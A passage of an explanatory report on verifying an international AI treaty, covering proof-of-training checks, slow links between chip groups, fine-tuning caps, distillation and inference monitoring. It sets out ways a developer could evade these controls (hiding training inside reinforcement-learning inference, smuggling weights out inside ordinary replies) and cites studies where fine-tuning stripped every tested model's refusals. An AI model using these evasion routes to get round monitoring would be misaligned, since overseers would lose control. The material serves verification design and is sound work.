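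The researchers tested this on GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps and saved a version every 1,000. When they joined the records of two different runs, the model's memory of earlier documents broke off at the join. When they made fake intermediate versions by blending two real ones, the usual pattern of memory was missing. They could also estimate how much of its declared data a developer had skipped. The tests used 1% of the data and about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. For the hypothetical model, that would take 38,000 chip-days, or about 420 chips for 90 days, not counting any parts of the training that the Verifier repeats.

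Choi and colleagues also make it hard to construct a false record by working backwards. The developer must derive both the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one document then changes the order of all the others, so the developer cannot swap out forbidden material afterwards and keep the rest of the record. Shavit points out that without random starting weights, a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended, and each might fall below the threshold.

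Undeclared data is the hardest to detect, because the memory test cannot find documents the Verifier doesn't know about. If the developer adds many of them in one stretch of training, the weights change by a suspicious amount, and the Verifier can confirm the addition by repeating that stretch. A modest addition to a few stretches would go undetected. The method also works only if the Verifier is allowed to see the data and the weights, so under a treaty the tests would have to run in the neutral data center.

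Later work has improved how training is repeated. *OPEN-1B* (2026), from Gensyn, describes a training run in which anyone can repeat any single step on one ordinary machine and get exactly the same numbers. Its developers did this by fixing the order in which chips add numbers and exchange results. They published all the data, code and saved versions so that many auditors could each check a few steps. No military laboratory would publish so much, but exact repetition would also be valuable if the material stayed secret, because the Verifier would no longer have to tolerate mismatches. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick fingerprints of a model's behavior with occasional repetition. They report little extra work for the developer, and their method can be used to determine whether a particular item was in the data.

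All of these models are small. Liu and Sharma's largest has about 2 billion weights. By the usual rule of thumb, the GPT-2 experiment took 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 15 million times as much. Choi and colleagues found that the memory effect gets clearer as models grow, which is encouraging, but they describe their tests as an opening proposal and do not claim to have ruled out every attack. Shavit sees one advantage for the Verifier, which can keep some tests secret so that the developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing what the Verifier will look for.

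### Limiting how chips are connected

States could avoid many of these secrets by restricting how the hardware is laid out and ignoring what the chips compute. During ordinary training, chips exchange huge amounts of data as they update the model together, whereas a service that answers users sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. Inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see any code.

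Initial figures suggest that a link of 10 million bits a second would carry the output of 128 chips running a model, but would make training across groups of chips much more expensive. At the rates in the earlier example, 2,000 tokens a second for each chip and 17 bits for each token, 128 chips send out about 4.4 million bits a second. Long documents and images coming in might need more capacity. In Rahman's simulation of training across groups of about 16 H100s or the equivalent, reducing the groups' connections from 100 million to 10 million bits a second raised the hardware cost of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP about ninetyfold. The increase would be smaller for groups of 128 chips, because each group could hold a larger part of the model.

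Harack and colleagues call such measures blunt but see a political advantage in them, since a Verifier who checks cables learns almost nothing sensitive. The measures make a large run slower and more expensive but do not prevent it, and they hamper permitted work that needs many linked chips. They are also hard to adjust, because changing the layout means rewiring data centers, whereas a committee can quickly change a FLOP limit.

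Fine-grained checks of plans and transcripts could support a real ban and leave permitted work at full speed. But they require much more information, and researchers have tried the technology only on small models. A treaty signed soon might begin with limits on cables and add checks of transcripts later. The main doubt is whether slow links will continue to obstruct training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research suggesting that developers could spread large-scale training over connections with a hundredth of the usual capacity.

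### Better algorithms

Thresholds limit compute because it is a rough guide to what a model can do, but it becomes less reliable every year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Rahman uses a factor of 3 for present conditions and assumes 1.5 under a strict treaty that also slowed research. The table shows how the compute needed for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall if each rate stayed constant.

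| Yearly improvement | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Time until one chip can do it in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 11 years | 22 years |
| 3 times | 4 years | 8 years |
| 60 times | 13 months | 26 months |

The estimates differ by a factor of twenty, so no one drafting a treaty today could know whether its threshold would last a decade or soon need replacing. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

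### Runs spread over many sites

In ordinary training, chips share their results after every step. A family of methods called DiLoCo lets each group of chips train its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. Because the groups need to communicate far less, an internet connection can replace the special cables of a data center.

The largest published run of this kind that Rahman found is Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights. Training it took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of MIRI's limit and a two-hundredth of California's threshold. Rahman's simulation suggests that a well-funded developer could exceed every threshold in the table of rules using groups of chips too small to require registration. But the simulation extrapolates far beyond the experiments behind its main efficiency figures, which used at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of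 the model. Rahman considers the results above 10²⁶ FLOP especially uncertain.

A strict treaty would also give cheats more time. Developers today avoid very long runs, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them. Rahman estimates the longest sensible run as

1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending).

At today's rates this comes to about four and a half months. If a treaty slowed all three, it would be about two years, long enough for a small group of chips to do a lot of training. A longer project also gives inspectors and informers more time to find it.

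*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls Mueller's position the most sceptical. He argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computers. This overstates the difficulty for the largest runs. Spreading a run over many sites wastes compute, so the developer needs more chips, and a good register becomes more useful. Each extra site also needs people to install and repair the machines, and any of them might reveal the run.

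Rahman expects two measures to work well against secret training by companies, namely a chip register with location checks and rewards for whistleblowers. Rahman rates the register as moderately effective against states and the rewards as less effective. Monitoring internet traffic would achieve little against either companies or states. Rahman also recommends that the treaty count memory as well as speed when it decides which groups of chips to register, since chips with a lot of memory can train larger models. Setting the registration limit at the memory of 16 H100s would raise the cost of secretly reaching 10²⁵ FLOP by about half. Barnett mentions that the registration limit could be lowered further, but that would make chip tracking harder and more intrusive.

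### Compute that moves elsewhere

Developers can also make a model more capable in ways that a limit on initial training does not count, by putting more compute into reinforcement learning or letting the finished model work longer on each question. MIRI's draft covers reinforcement learning with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for later training. To apply that limit, inspectors must be able to recognise reinforcement learning, much of which can pass for ordinary inference because it consists of running the model.

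The best available proof of training also does not work for reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues require the developer to fix the data before the run begins, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own data during training. They say their protocol does not apply in this case, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the idea. The more compute developers put into reinforcement learning, the less of a model's history a Verifier can confirm by these methods, even if the total FLOP stays within the limit.

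Extra computation at inference is a smaller problem for now. Barnett argues that if dangerous results need a lot of inference, only large clusters can produce them, which a treaty of this kind would already monitor. This argument would fail if better algorithms also reduced the amount of inference needed.

### How a treaty could keep up

MIRI's draft lets a technical secretariat change the thresholds. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the secretariat would have to cut the training threshold to a tenth about every two years, and if they improved sixtyfold, about every seven months. Each cut would mean inspecting ten times as many chips. It would also come too late for models that developers had trained legally under the old limit, because a state can hardly prove that it has deleted every copy.

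Capability tests measure what the treaty is meant to limit more directly than a FLOP count does, so better algorithms do not make them obsolete in the same way. Harack and colleagues would combine them with an approved training plan and a proof of training. An examiner who knows what data a model was trained on can choose better questions and has a better chance of spotting a developer who trained it to hide something. But Scher and Thiergart say the science of such tests is still in its early stages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that even perfect proof that a model scored below a limit would not show that the limit was set at the right level. Tests also require a model to examine, so a treaty that relied on them alone would permit a dangerous training run and then try to contain the result. They therefore work better as a supplement to a FLOP limit than as a replacement.

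Barnett proposes slowing algorithmic progress, and argues that governments would probably need some limits on AI research to hold back AI for more than a few months. Relatively few people can advance the most capable models, so inspectors could interview them regularly, and a government might struggle to recruit many of them in secret. Barnett acknowledges that researchers can move to countries outside the treaty, that states may refuse access to classified programs, and that interviews are of little use once AI systems can do the research themselves. Still, Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can take back a published method, whereas governments could repair a broken monitoring system.

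How much this matters depends on the purpose of the rule. A cap on training compute fails once a dangerous model can be trained with less compute than the cap allows. A requirement to declare the largest runs stays more useful, because the most advanced developers are likely to keep using as many chips as they can get, and Shavit expects runs near the frontier to remain detectable with few inspections. With a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, such a requirement could still warn governments of the biggest projects for years, though a growing number of capable models would fall below the threshold and go undeclared.

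## Rules on fine-tuning and other changes to a trained model

Training limits apply to the compute used to create a model, but people can keep changing the model for years afterwards with a tiny fraction of that compute. A treaty can regulate the largest of these changes by measuring the compute they use, but regulating the small ones would require controlling the model itself, which is much harder.

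### What a small change costs

The rule of thumb for training, six operations per weight for every token, also works for fine-tuning. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion weights and trains it further on 100 million tokens, roughly a thousand books. This takes

6 × 70 billion × 100 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

A single eight-chip server would finish this much computation in under four hours at the speed assumed for training runs, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip with the chips 40% busy. MIRI's draft treaty has the lowest threshold of the rules compared earlier. It requires a declaration at 10²² FLOP, about 240 times as much computation.

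Chip accounting doesn't help much either, because the job takes only about 1.2 chip-days. In the hypothetical country with a million chips, a Verifier who accounted for 99.5% of the chip-time would still miss enough for 1.5 million such jobs. The server also might not be in the accounts, because MIRI's draft lets owners keep up to 16 H100s unregistered.

A threshold low enough to catch this job would cover almost every firm and university that adapts a model to its own work, and some harmful changes would still fall below it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a few harmful examples were enough to suppress a model's refusals, and cases where harmless fine-tuning accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. An honest company could therefore violate a treaty banning models without safeguards and not notice.

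### Two claims a state might have to prove

Harack and colleagues distinguish a claim about hardware from a claim about a model. A state might claim that all changes made to models on certain chips follow the rules, or that nobody has ever modified a particular model unlawfully, on any chips anywhere.

The Verifier can check the claim about hardware using only the commitments and sampled repeat calculations already described for data centers. Repeating a four-hour job takes little computing, but the Verifier first has to find the forbidden job among all the others. If each record covers one chip for one hour, it would need about 900 million random checks to have a 95% chance of finding the job in the example, or a tenth of all the records the country produces in a year. Sampling can therefore deter a company from breaking the rules routinely, but it will probably miss a single violation.

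The claim about a model is different because a model is a file. Changing a copy leaves the original as it was, so inspecting the original can't show whether someone has changed a copy. Even one copy outside the state's control makes the claim impossible to prove, so the state must either know where every copy is or make the model so resistant to change that stray copies don't matter.

Harack and colleagues think rules that cover only some of the hardware might still be useful, because they would at least bind customers who have to rent their chips. Harack and colleagues also consider a ban on using regulated hardware to run any model that came from unverified hardware, but they suspect that the widespread use of open models makes this impractical.

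### Keeping the weights in guarded places

Controlling every copy of a model means keeping the weights in a few secure buildings. Each building would either have no connection to outside networks or have recording devices on every cable leaving it. The developer could keep the model there or transfer it securely to another approved institution. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar arrangement for monitoring how people use a model, with strong security to keep the weights inside the data center and close monitoring of the data center itself. They say that work on protecting the weights from theft has to start early.

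Customers could still have models adapted to their needs. Some developers already fine-tune models on data that customers send them, while keeping the weights. The developer can refuse data that looks dangerous, but Hossain and colleagues cite studies in which researchers designed data that passed such filters and still made the model harmful. Inspectors would therefore have to test the fine-tuned model as well as the data.

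The buildings would have to be very secure, because a state cannot recall a leaked model, even if it later repairs the leak. At one byte per weight, the 70-billion-weight model takes up 70 gigabytes. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues calculated for their gateway, 40 million bits a second could leak out hidden in ordinary replies, enough to smuggle out the whole model in under four hours.

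Guarding the weights also comes too late for models whose weights are already public. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that in mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them open-weight. The draft treats stopping people from using these models as infeasible and aims only to prevent large modifications.

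To control every copy of future models, the rule would have to ban publishing the weights of any model it covers. Universities and small companies that depend on open models would lose a great deal, and so would countries whose developers compete by giving their models away. A treaty could limit these losses by applying the ban only to models that fail a test for dangerous abilities, but negotiators would have to agree on the test.

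### Models that resist modification

If people could not usefully modify a model, developers could publish it without losing control over what it can do. Harack and colleagues describe the ideal as a model that takes about as much compute to fine-tune as to train from scratch. An ordinary compute threshold for training would then cover fine-tuning too.

Early results encouraged this hope. Harack and colleagues considered two methods published in 2024, SOPHON and TAR, to be exploratory work with some success. TAR simulates attacks during training so that the model learns to keep its safeguards when someone later tries to remove them. Papers on such defences often reported that the defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. But when other researchers attacked the defences, the best lasted only a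 few hundred steps, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite.

Hossain and colleagues then tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including TAR and four other defended versions of one model. They tried nine kinds of attack on each model, with 40 attempts to find the best settings for each attack. A scoring program rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model, defended or not, scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after at least one attack.

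These results are strong evidence against relying on refusals, since a state could put much more effort into finding attacks than the researchers did. They don't show that the altered models would be much help to someone making a weapon, because a model that doesn't refuse may still lack the necessary knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a different approach, filtering dangerous material out of the data before initial training. The model then lacks the knowledge, so an attacker has to teach it the subject instead of just removing its refusals. Models trained on data filtered for biological threats resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning, more than any comparable study had attempted. Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back.

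This is the most promising result so far, but it falls far short of what a treaty needs. The eight-chip server could train the 70-billion-weight model on 300 million tokens in about 11 hours. If the developer originally trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the ideal set by Harack and colleagues would require it to resist about 50,000 times as much fine-tuning. Filtering would probably stop amateurs and reduce accidents, but it probably wouldn't stop a government with a biological weapons program, which would have its own documents to train the model on and more than one server.

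Filtering also has to happen before training, so a treaty would have to require it in the rules on training runs. Filtering cannot help with models that already exist.

Even perfect tamper resistance would have drawbacks. A company that discovered a safety problem in a published model might be unable to train it away. Safety testers sometimes fine-tune a model to bring out hidden abilities, such as those a developer has locked behind a password, and they would lose this method. A dishonest developer could use tamper resistance to keep such abilities locked. Harack and colleagues suggest that a model might resist change only on a few regulated subjects, but they don't know whether this is possible.

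### A third of the original compute, or a fixed cap

Existing and draft rules focus on large changes to trained models because nobody can yet control small changes to open models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports disagreement over whether compute thresholds should count only the initial training or also later training and use. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, only MIRI's sets a numerical cap on later training.

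The EU's AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", usually the company that developed it. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) set an indicative threshold for when someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider: the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A modifier who exceeds that threshold has to document only the changes and the new data. If the original belongs to the Act's most strictly regulated class, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess the risks, because the original developer could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

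If modifiers cannot estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models in the strictest class and a third of 10²³ FLOP for the rest. For example, initial training of the 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit would be a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. A modifier who could not estimate the original compute would face a limit of 3.3 × 10²², more than 60 times lower.

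MIRI's draft applies its cap of 10²³ FLOP to any further training of models that existed before the treaty, as well as to the later training of new models. Otherwise, a developer could further train one of the largest existing models under the limit for new models, which is ten times higher. The table shows how much training each rule would allow for the two example models.

| | 70 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
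| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial training | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Commission's one-third mark | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| New text allowed below that mark | 5 trillion tokens | 5.6 trillion tokens |
| MIRI's cap on later training | 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
| New text allowed below that cap | 240 billion tokens | 17 billion tokens |

The Commission chose a relative test so that the same change would count equally for large and small models. MIRI's fixed cap is much stricter for large models, which suits a treaty meant to stop the most capable models from improving. The Commission uses its test to decide who must do the paperwork, while MIRI wants to forbid changes above its cap.

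Neither would affect the thousand-book job. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning falls outside the one-third test, and the guidelines describe the test as mainly meant for the future. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers over these models took effect on August 2, 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

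MIRI's cap on modifications would be easier to break in secret than its limit on new models. Sixteen unregistered H100s would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit on new models, but six months to reach the 10²³ FLOP cap on modifications. As worded, both rules apply to one modification or run at a time, so several companies could each train the same model a little further without breaking them. To prevent this, a treaty would need to count the companies' training together.

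### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the kind of later training that compute thresholds suit best, because developers use it on a large scale to add abilities.

Suppose a developer has the trillion-weight model make 10 million attempts at tasks, each 10,000 tokens long. Producing text takes about two operations per weight per token, so the attempts take 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the model on all of them takes another 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The total would occupy about 260 chips for 90 days. A site of that size would be too small for satellites to detect, but it would appear on any register that covers groups of more than 16 chips.

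Whether the example exceeds MIRI's cap depends on whether discarded attempts count. If the developer trains only on the best tenth of the attempts, training falls to 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the cap, but generating all the attempts still takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP. MIRI's draft includes reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run but leaves unclear whether discarded attempts count. The Commission has a clearer rule for private data that a model generates. If a developer produces 100 samples and keeps 10, the compute for all 100 counts toward the model's total. Counted that way, the example comes to 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above MIRI's cap.

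A treaty should probably adopt the Commission's rule, since otherwise developers could move most of their compute into the attempts and report only the compute that followed. The Commission's rule leaves one similar gap, because it does not count the compute used to train a separate model that scores the attempts.

Counting the attempts also spares inspectors from having to decide which part of the work was training and which was inference, as long as they can tell that the same project did both. For that, they need records that link the attempts to the model trained on them. A company that wanted to cheat would label the attempts as ordinary customer service and later train on the best ones.

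MIRI's draft could also restrict methods directly. Above 10²² FLOP, developers could use only techniques on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check the code and approve the run in writing. For example, the treaty could permit reinforcement learning for medical imaging but not for long-term planning. The list would need constant revision, and inspectors would have to recognise a forbidden technique even if it had a new name.

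### Distillation

Guarding a model's weights doesn't stop others from copying its abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, usually a larger one. The student can acquire much of the teacher's skill in a particular subject.

Distillation also makes it unclear how much compute was used to make a model. Suppose the trillion-weight model writes a trillion tokens of text, and a developer trains a student model with 5 billion weights on all of it. The student's own training takes 3 × 10²² FLOP, and writing the text takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The initial training of the trillion-weight model took 10²⁶ FLOP.

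| Counting rule | Compute counted for the student |
| --- | --- |
| Commission, if the text is public | 3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Commission, if the text is private | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁶ FLOP |

The Commission leaves out all of the teacher's training. It also leaves out the writing of any publicly available text, because such text may be impossible to tell from other public material. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which proposes limits on training and inference, counts all of the teacher's training in the student's total.

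Both approaches have problems. Under the Commission's rule, the student in the example stays far below 10²⁵ FLOP, even if it is nearly as capable as the teacher in some dangerous subject. The Commission can still place a model in its strictest class because of what the model can do, but it has to notice the model first. If a teacher's compute counted toward its student's total, a weak model on a phone might face the same rules as the largest model. That approach would also be difficult to apply to a developer who collects text from the web, some of which other models generated.

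Distillation is easier to check when both models are on registered chips. The neutral data center could compare the student's training data with the teacher's recorded outputs, without either company showing its files to the other. This comparison would fail if the student's developer used an unregistered server, or bought access through many small accounts and paraphrased the outputs. The company that runs the teacher would then have to notice the unusual pattern of requests, so distillation is partly a problem for rules on inference.

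For a cap on capability, testing the finished student model seems better than tracing which models it was derived from. The student is small, so testing it takes little compute, and the tests measure the capability that the treaty limits. Records of which models a student was derived from could still help inspectors decide which small models to test, because a student of a very capable teacher deserves more attention than its own compute alone would justify.

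### Models that keep learning in use

Most rules assume that training ends and that inspectors can then test the result, but a model that keeps learning from its users has no final version. Harack and colleagues call this continued training online learning and group it with fine-tuning, because in both cases a Verifier has to follow a series of changes to a model that has already passed inspection.

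If the 70-billion-weight model learned from 100 million new tokens every day, each update would take the same 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP as the job at the start. No single update would come close to a threshold, but together they would pass 10²² FLOP after about eight months and 10²³ after six and a half years. A treaty would therefore have to count a model's compute over its whole life. The Commission's guidelines already tell developers to track their compute over a model's lifecycle in case the total reaches 10²⁵ FLOP.

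Adding up the compute used on a model does not show whether it has become dangerous. Every update also changes the weights, so the string that identified the approved version no longer matches the version in use. Inspectors could insist on testing each version, but daily tests of thousands of models would be expensive, and developers would learn what the tests contained. Inspectors could instead approve the procedure for updating a model, with limits on the sources of data and the size of each change, and test versions at random. MIRI's draft offers a modest precedent, since it would let inspectors approve a set of small changes to a training run in advance and have the developer report each one.

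This would work best for models in guarded data centers, where the operator can commit to each day's data and each new version. But much of that data would be users' private conversations, which the neutral data center would have to handle to repeat an update. Choi and colleagues' checks would also fail here, as they do for reinforcement learning, because the data is not fixed in advance.

A model can also improve without any change to its weights. For example, a company might let it save notes about past tasks and read them before the next one, so that it gets better at breaking into a certain kind of network. Comparing versions of the weights would not reveal this improvement. MIRI's definition of a training run covers only processes that change a model's weights, so rules on inference would have to limit what such a system learns.

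## Rules on inference in data centers

Most proposals would let a company keep running a model that it trained legally. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, presents this as a reason to join, since a country can keep using its AI chips as long as supervisors can verify that the use is safe. Inspectors therefore have to confirm that chips declared for inference are not secretly training a model. A treaty may also restrict the inference itself, for example by allowing only approved models or forbidding help with biological weapons. Inspectors would need much more private information to check these rules.

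### How inference differs from training

During inference, a group of chips receives text and sends text back. At 17 bits per token, an exchange of 2,000 tokens comes to 34,000 bits.

Training produces far more traffic than inference. Typically, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the same model and train it on different text. After every step, the groups send one another the changes they have calculated for the model, with one number for each weight. At two bytes per number, the changes for the made-up model with a trillion weights take up 16 trillion bits. Developers can also divide the model's layers among the groups, but then each group has to pass on its intermediate results. These might be 16,000 numbers for every token, about 15,000 times as much data as the token itself.

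Training also uses more memory than inference. Inference needs memory for the weights and temporary data on current conversations. Training must also store proposed changes to the weights and running averages of earlier changes, and a common method uses 16 bytes per weight in total. The made-up model would need about 160 chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each for training, compared with ten to run one copy. Because only training changes the weights, a Verifier who could hash them twice, an hour apart, would get the same result only during inference.

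Finally, training produces a new model, and someone has to copy that file out of the building to use it elsewhere.

### Slow links between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart's plan to join groups of 128 chips with slow links relies on the difference in network traffic between training and inference. Each group's network equipment would have a physical switch with two positions. One would allow ordinary data center speeds, such as 400 billion bits a second, and the other would allow perhaps 1 million bits a second. Inspectors and cameras could check the switch's position. The aim is to make a large training run take about 100 times as long.

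The table shows how long different items would take to pass through one such link, for the model with a trillion weights.

| Item | 400 billion bits a second | 10 million | 1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One exchange of 2,000 tokens | Under a microsecond | 3 milliseconds | 34 milliseconds |
| One training update | 40 seconds | 19 days | 185 days |
| The same update at one bit per weight | 2.5 seconds | 28 hours | 12 days |
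| The whole model | 20 seconds | 9 days | 93 days |

The slowest setting would be very effective against training but may be too slow for a modern service, because a busy group of 128 chips sends out about 4.4 million bits a second. Scher and Thiergart call their numbers illustrative and would set the real ones with developers' help.

At 10 million bits a second, the result depends on how much a cheat can reduce the data that the groups exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart cite early research suggesting that a thief could compress a model's weights to about one bit each. If training updates could be compressed as much, and the groups exchanged them only a hundred times during the run, the exchanges would take about four months. Nobody has shown that a model of this size would learn well under those conditions. But methods that let groups communicate less often are improving, so negotiators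 would have to review the limit regularly.

Loading a model is a more immediate problem, because an operator can't wait nine days to install one. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing full speed at intervals, such as once every 48 hours. However, an operator could cheat by sending a training update in 40 seconds at full speed. It would be safer to allow full speed only for traffic entering the group, and to record that traffic so the Verifier can confirm it was an approved model.

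A hidden radio could also bypass the cables. Scher and Thiergart note that a connection as fast as a 5G phone's, about 500 million bits a second, might be enough for a group to take part in training. They suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

Smaller groups of chips would restrict inference as well. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, doesn't fit on eight H100s at its usual precision, so an operator whose chips were in isolated groups of four could not run it efficiently. A treaty could therefore limit group size to limit the size of the models a site runs. The operator can undo the grouping by changing the network equipment, which is convenient if the rules change but also makes it easy for a state to leave the treaty and start training.

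Article VII of MIRI's draft would let its technical body impose link limits of this kind. The body could also cap how many operations a chip performs each second or how fast it reads its memory. A cap on operations can separate inference from training because a chip writing a reply has to read all its weights for each new token but does little arithmetic with each one. In training, the chip processes many tokens at once and does much more arithmetic for each weight it reads. The separation is imperfect because inference also takes a lot of arithmetic when a model reads a long document or answers many users together, as efficient services do. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the draft would require the owner to switch them off.

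### Checking the declared replies

Network records and reruns of a sample of the calculations can provide more direct evidence. If the declared model reproduces the recorded replies, the Verifier knows that the declared inference took place and can calculate how much computing it needed.

The made-up model needs two operations per weight for each token, so ten chips running it can produce about 170 million tokens a day. If the company declares 100 million, 42% of the chips' capacity is unexplained. The gap may be innocent, because demand falls at night and chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. But in the building with 29,000 chips, 42% of capacity equals about 12,000 chips, enough to repeat the whole training run in eight months.

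Slow links would make that spare capacity much less useful, because it would be spread across more than 200 groups that could not easily train one model together. Inspectors could use power readings to check whether the chips were really idle. Scher and Thiergart doubt that these readings would be enough to classify a chip's work if a state were trying to disguise it. They think temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could learn what the declared work normally looks like.

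### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning undermines these distinctions because much of it is inference. While the model writes its attempts at a task, the weights stay fixed and only text leaves the group. Repeating the calculation would reproduce the declared text, just as it would for a customer's question.

In the earlier example, a developer trained the trillion-weight model on the best tenth of 10 million attempts, and generating the attempts took 77% of the computation. A cheat could generate the attempts openly on declared chips and hide only the training. If each chip had 125 gigabytes of memory, which some chips on sale already exceed, the training would fit inside one group of 128 chips and take about two weeks. Slow links between groups would not affect it, because the heavy traffic would stay within the group.

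The records might still contain clues to training. The prompts would look like exercises with answers that a program can check, and the replies would go to the developer instead of to customers. A careful cheat could disguise both. The new weights would be harder to disguise. The developer has to load them onto the inference chips after each round of training so that the improved model can make the next attempts. If those chips may run only approved models, each round needs a new approval. This would obstruct the usual method, which takes many rounds, but a developer could still do one large round and use the resulting model elsewhere.

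*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses rules on training data. A treaty could limit how much of this data AI systems may write, which models may write it, or which subjects the AI-written data may cover. Inspectors could then look for AI-written text in the training data, although such rules would probably be hard to define, according to the paper.

The same paper raises a further difficulty for treaties that restrict AI research. If the chips run a model that can do such research, inspectors have to make sure that nobody uses it to do so. Proof that the chips only did inference would not be enough, because the model might be doing the forbidden research through inference. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart concentrated on initial training but said later agreements might have to focus on inference or on training after the initial run.

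### Rules on use, and what each requires

Harack and colleagues consider rules on using models generally harder to verify than rules on developing them. The same model serves very different people in different places, and the evidence is more private. Even a small amount of use can help someone make a weapon, so the Verifier may have to examine a large share of all use. Most methods of proving what a model computed are also many times slower than the inference.

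They list several rules that states might still enforce on monitored chips. The rules differ in how much the Verifier needs to know.

| Rule | What the Verifier needs to know | A way around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run only approved models | Which model ran on which chips | Use unmonitored chips |
| Limit computing per user | Who each user is and how much they used | Open many accounts |
| Refuse certain subjects | What users and the model wrote | Split a project into harmless questions |
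| Reserve sensitive help for certain users | What they wrote, who they are and why they may ask | Borrow an approved user's account |

A rule that allows only approved models is the easiest to check. The developer submits a model for testing, and if it passes, the Verifier keeps a hash of its weights, a fingerprint that will not match any other model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could also encrypt a model so that only certain chips can run it, though a state could defeat this by extracting a chip's secret key. The rule depends on the initial tests, because a model that passes them but can help a criminal will still have a valid fingerprint.

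Limits on computing per user would restrict people who want a model to work on one problem for a very long time. If the limit were 10 million tokens a day, someone with 50 accounts could use 500 million, so the company would have to verify its customers' identities. Harack and colleagues do not cover how to design such an identity system.

### Inference plans and transcripts

Harack and colleagues propose that the operator declare an inference plan in advance so that compliance with these rules can be checked. A complete plan contains everything needed to reproduce the model's replies, including the model, the chips it will run on, and the rules for its use. For example, a plan might name ten chips and one model fingerprint, allow up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning per question, and let only verified security teams ask how to break into a network. Groups of users with different rights would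 have separate plans, and Harack and colleagues suggest that it might be unwise to serve them all through the same connection. If the treaty only requires operators to use approved models, a plan that lists model fingerprints and chips may be enough.

An inference transcript records what happened afterwards. To be useful, it must contain at least the fingerprint, the input and output text, and details such as the time. A Verifier with the plan, the transcript and enough computing power can repeat an exchange to check that it is genuine.

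Before inference starts, the Verifier can examine the plan and the hidden instructions the company gives the model at the start of each conversation. The chips can stay locked until they receive a signed plan, and then accept only signed software. Harack and colleagues expect that these locks would have to control a whole group of chips, because a single chip may hold only a fraction of the model and cannot be used to identify which model the group is running.

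While the model is running, software can check a reply before the user receives it. This is the only stage at which a forbidden answer can be stopped. The software can also examine the reasoning that some models write before answering, which may be too long or too sensitive to store. These checks slow the service and require the Verifier to put its tests on the Prover's machines, where the Prover may try to read them.

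After replies have gone out, the neutral data center can check a random sample of them much more thoroughly by running a full copy of the model with the same random numbers and comparing every token. By then, though, a user who asked for something dangerous already has it.

### What random checks can catch

Consider the 29,000 chips that trained the made-up model and now run 2,900 copies of it. At full speed, with 2,000 tokens per exchange, they handle about 250 million exchanges a day. Suppose the company secretly sends 0.1% of these, or 250,000, to an unapproved model. By the sampling formula used earlier, the chance that 3,000 random checks find at least one is

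1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

One copy of the model would take about 50 minutes to repeat 3,000 exchanges. If the examiners recognised only half of the violations they saw, they would need about 6,000 checks.

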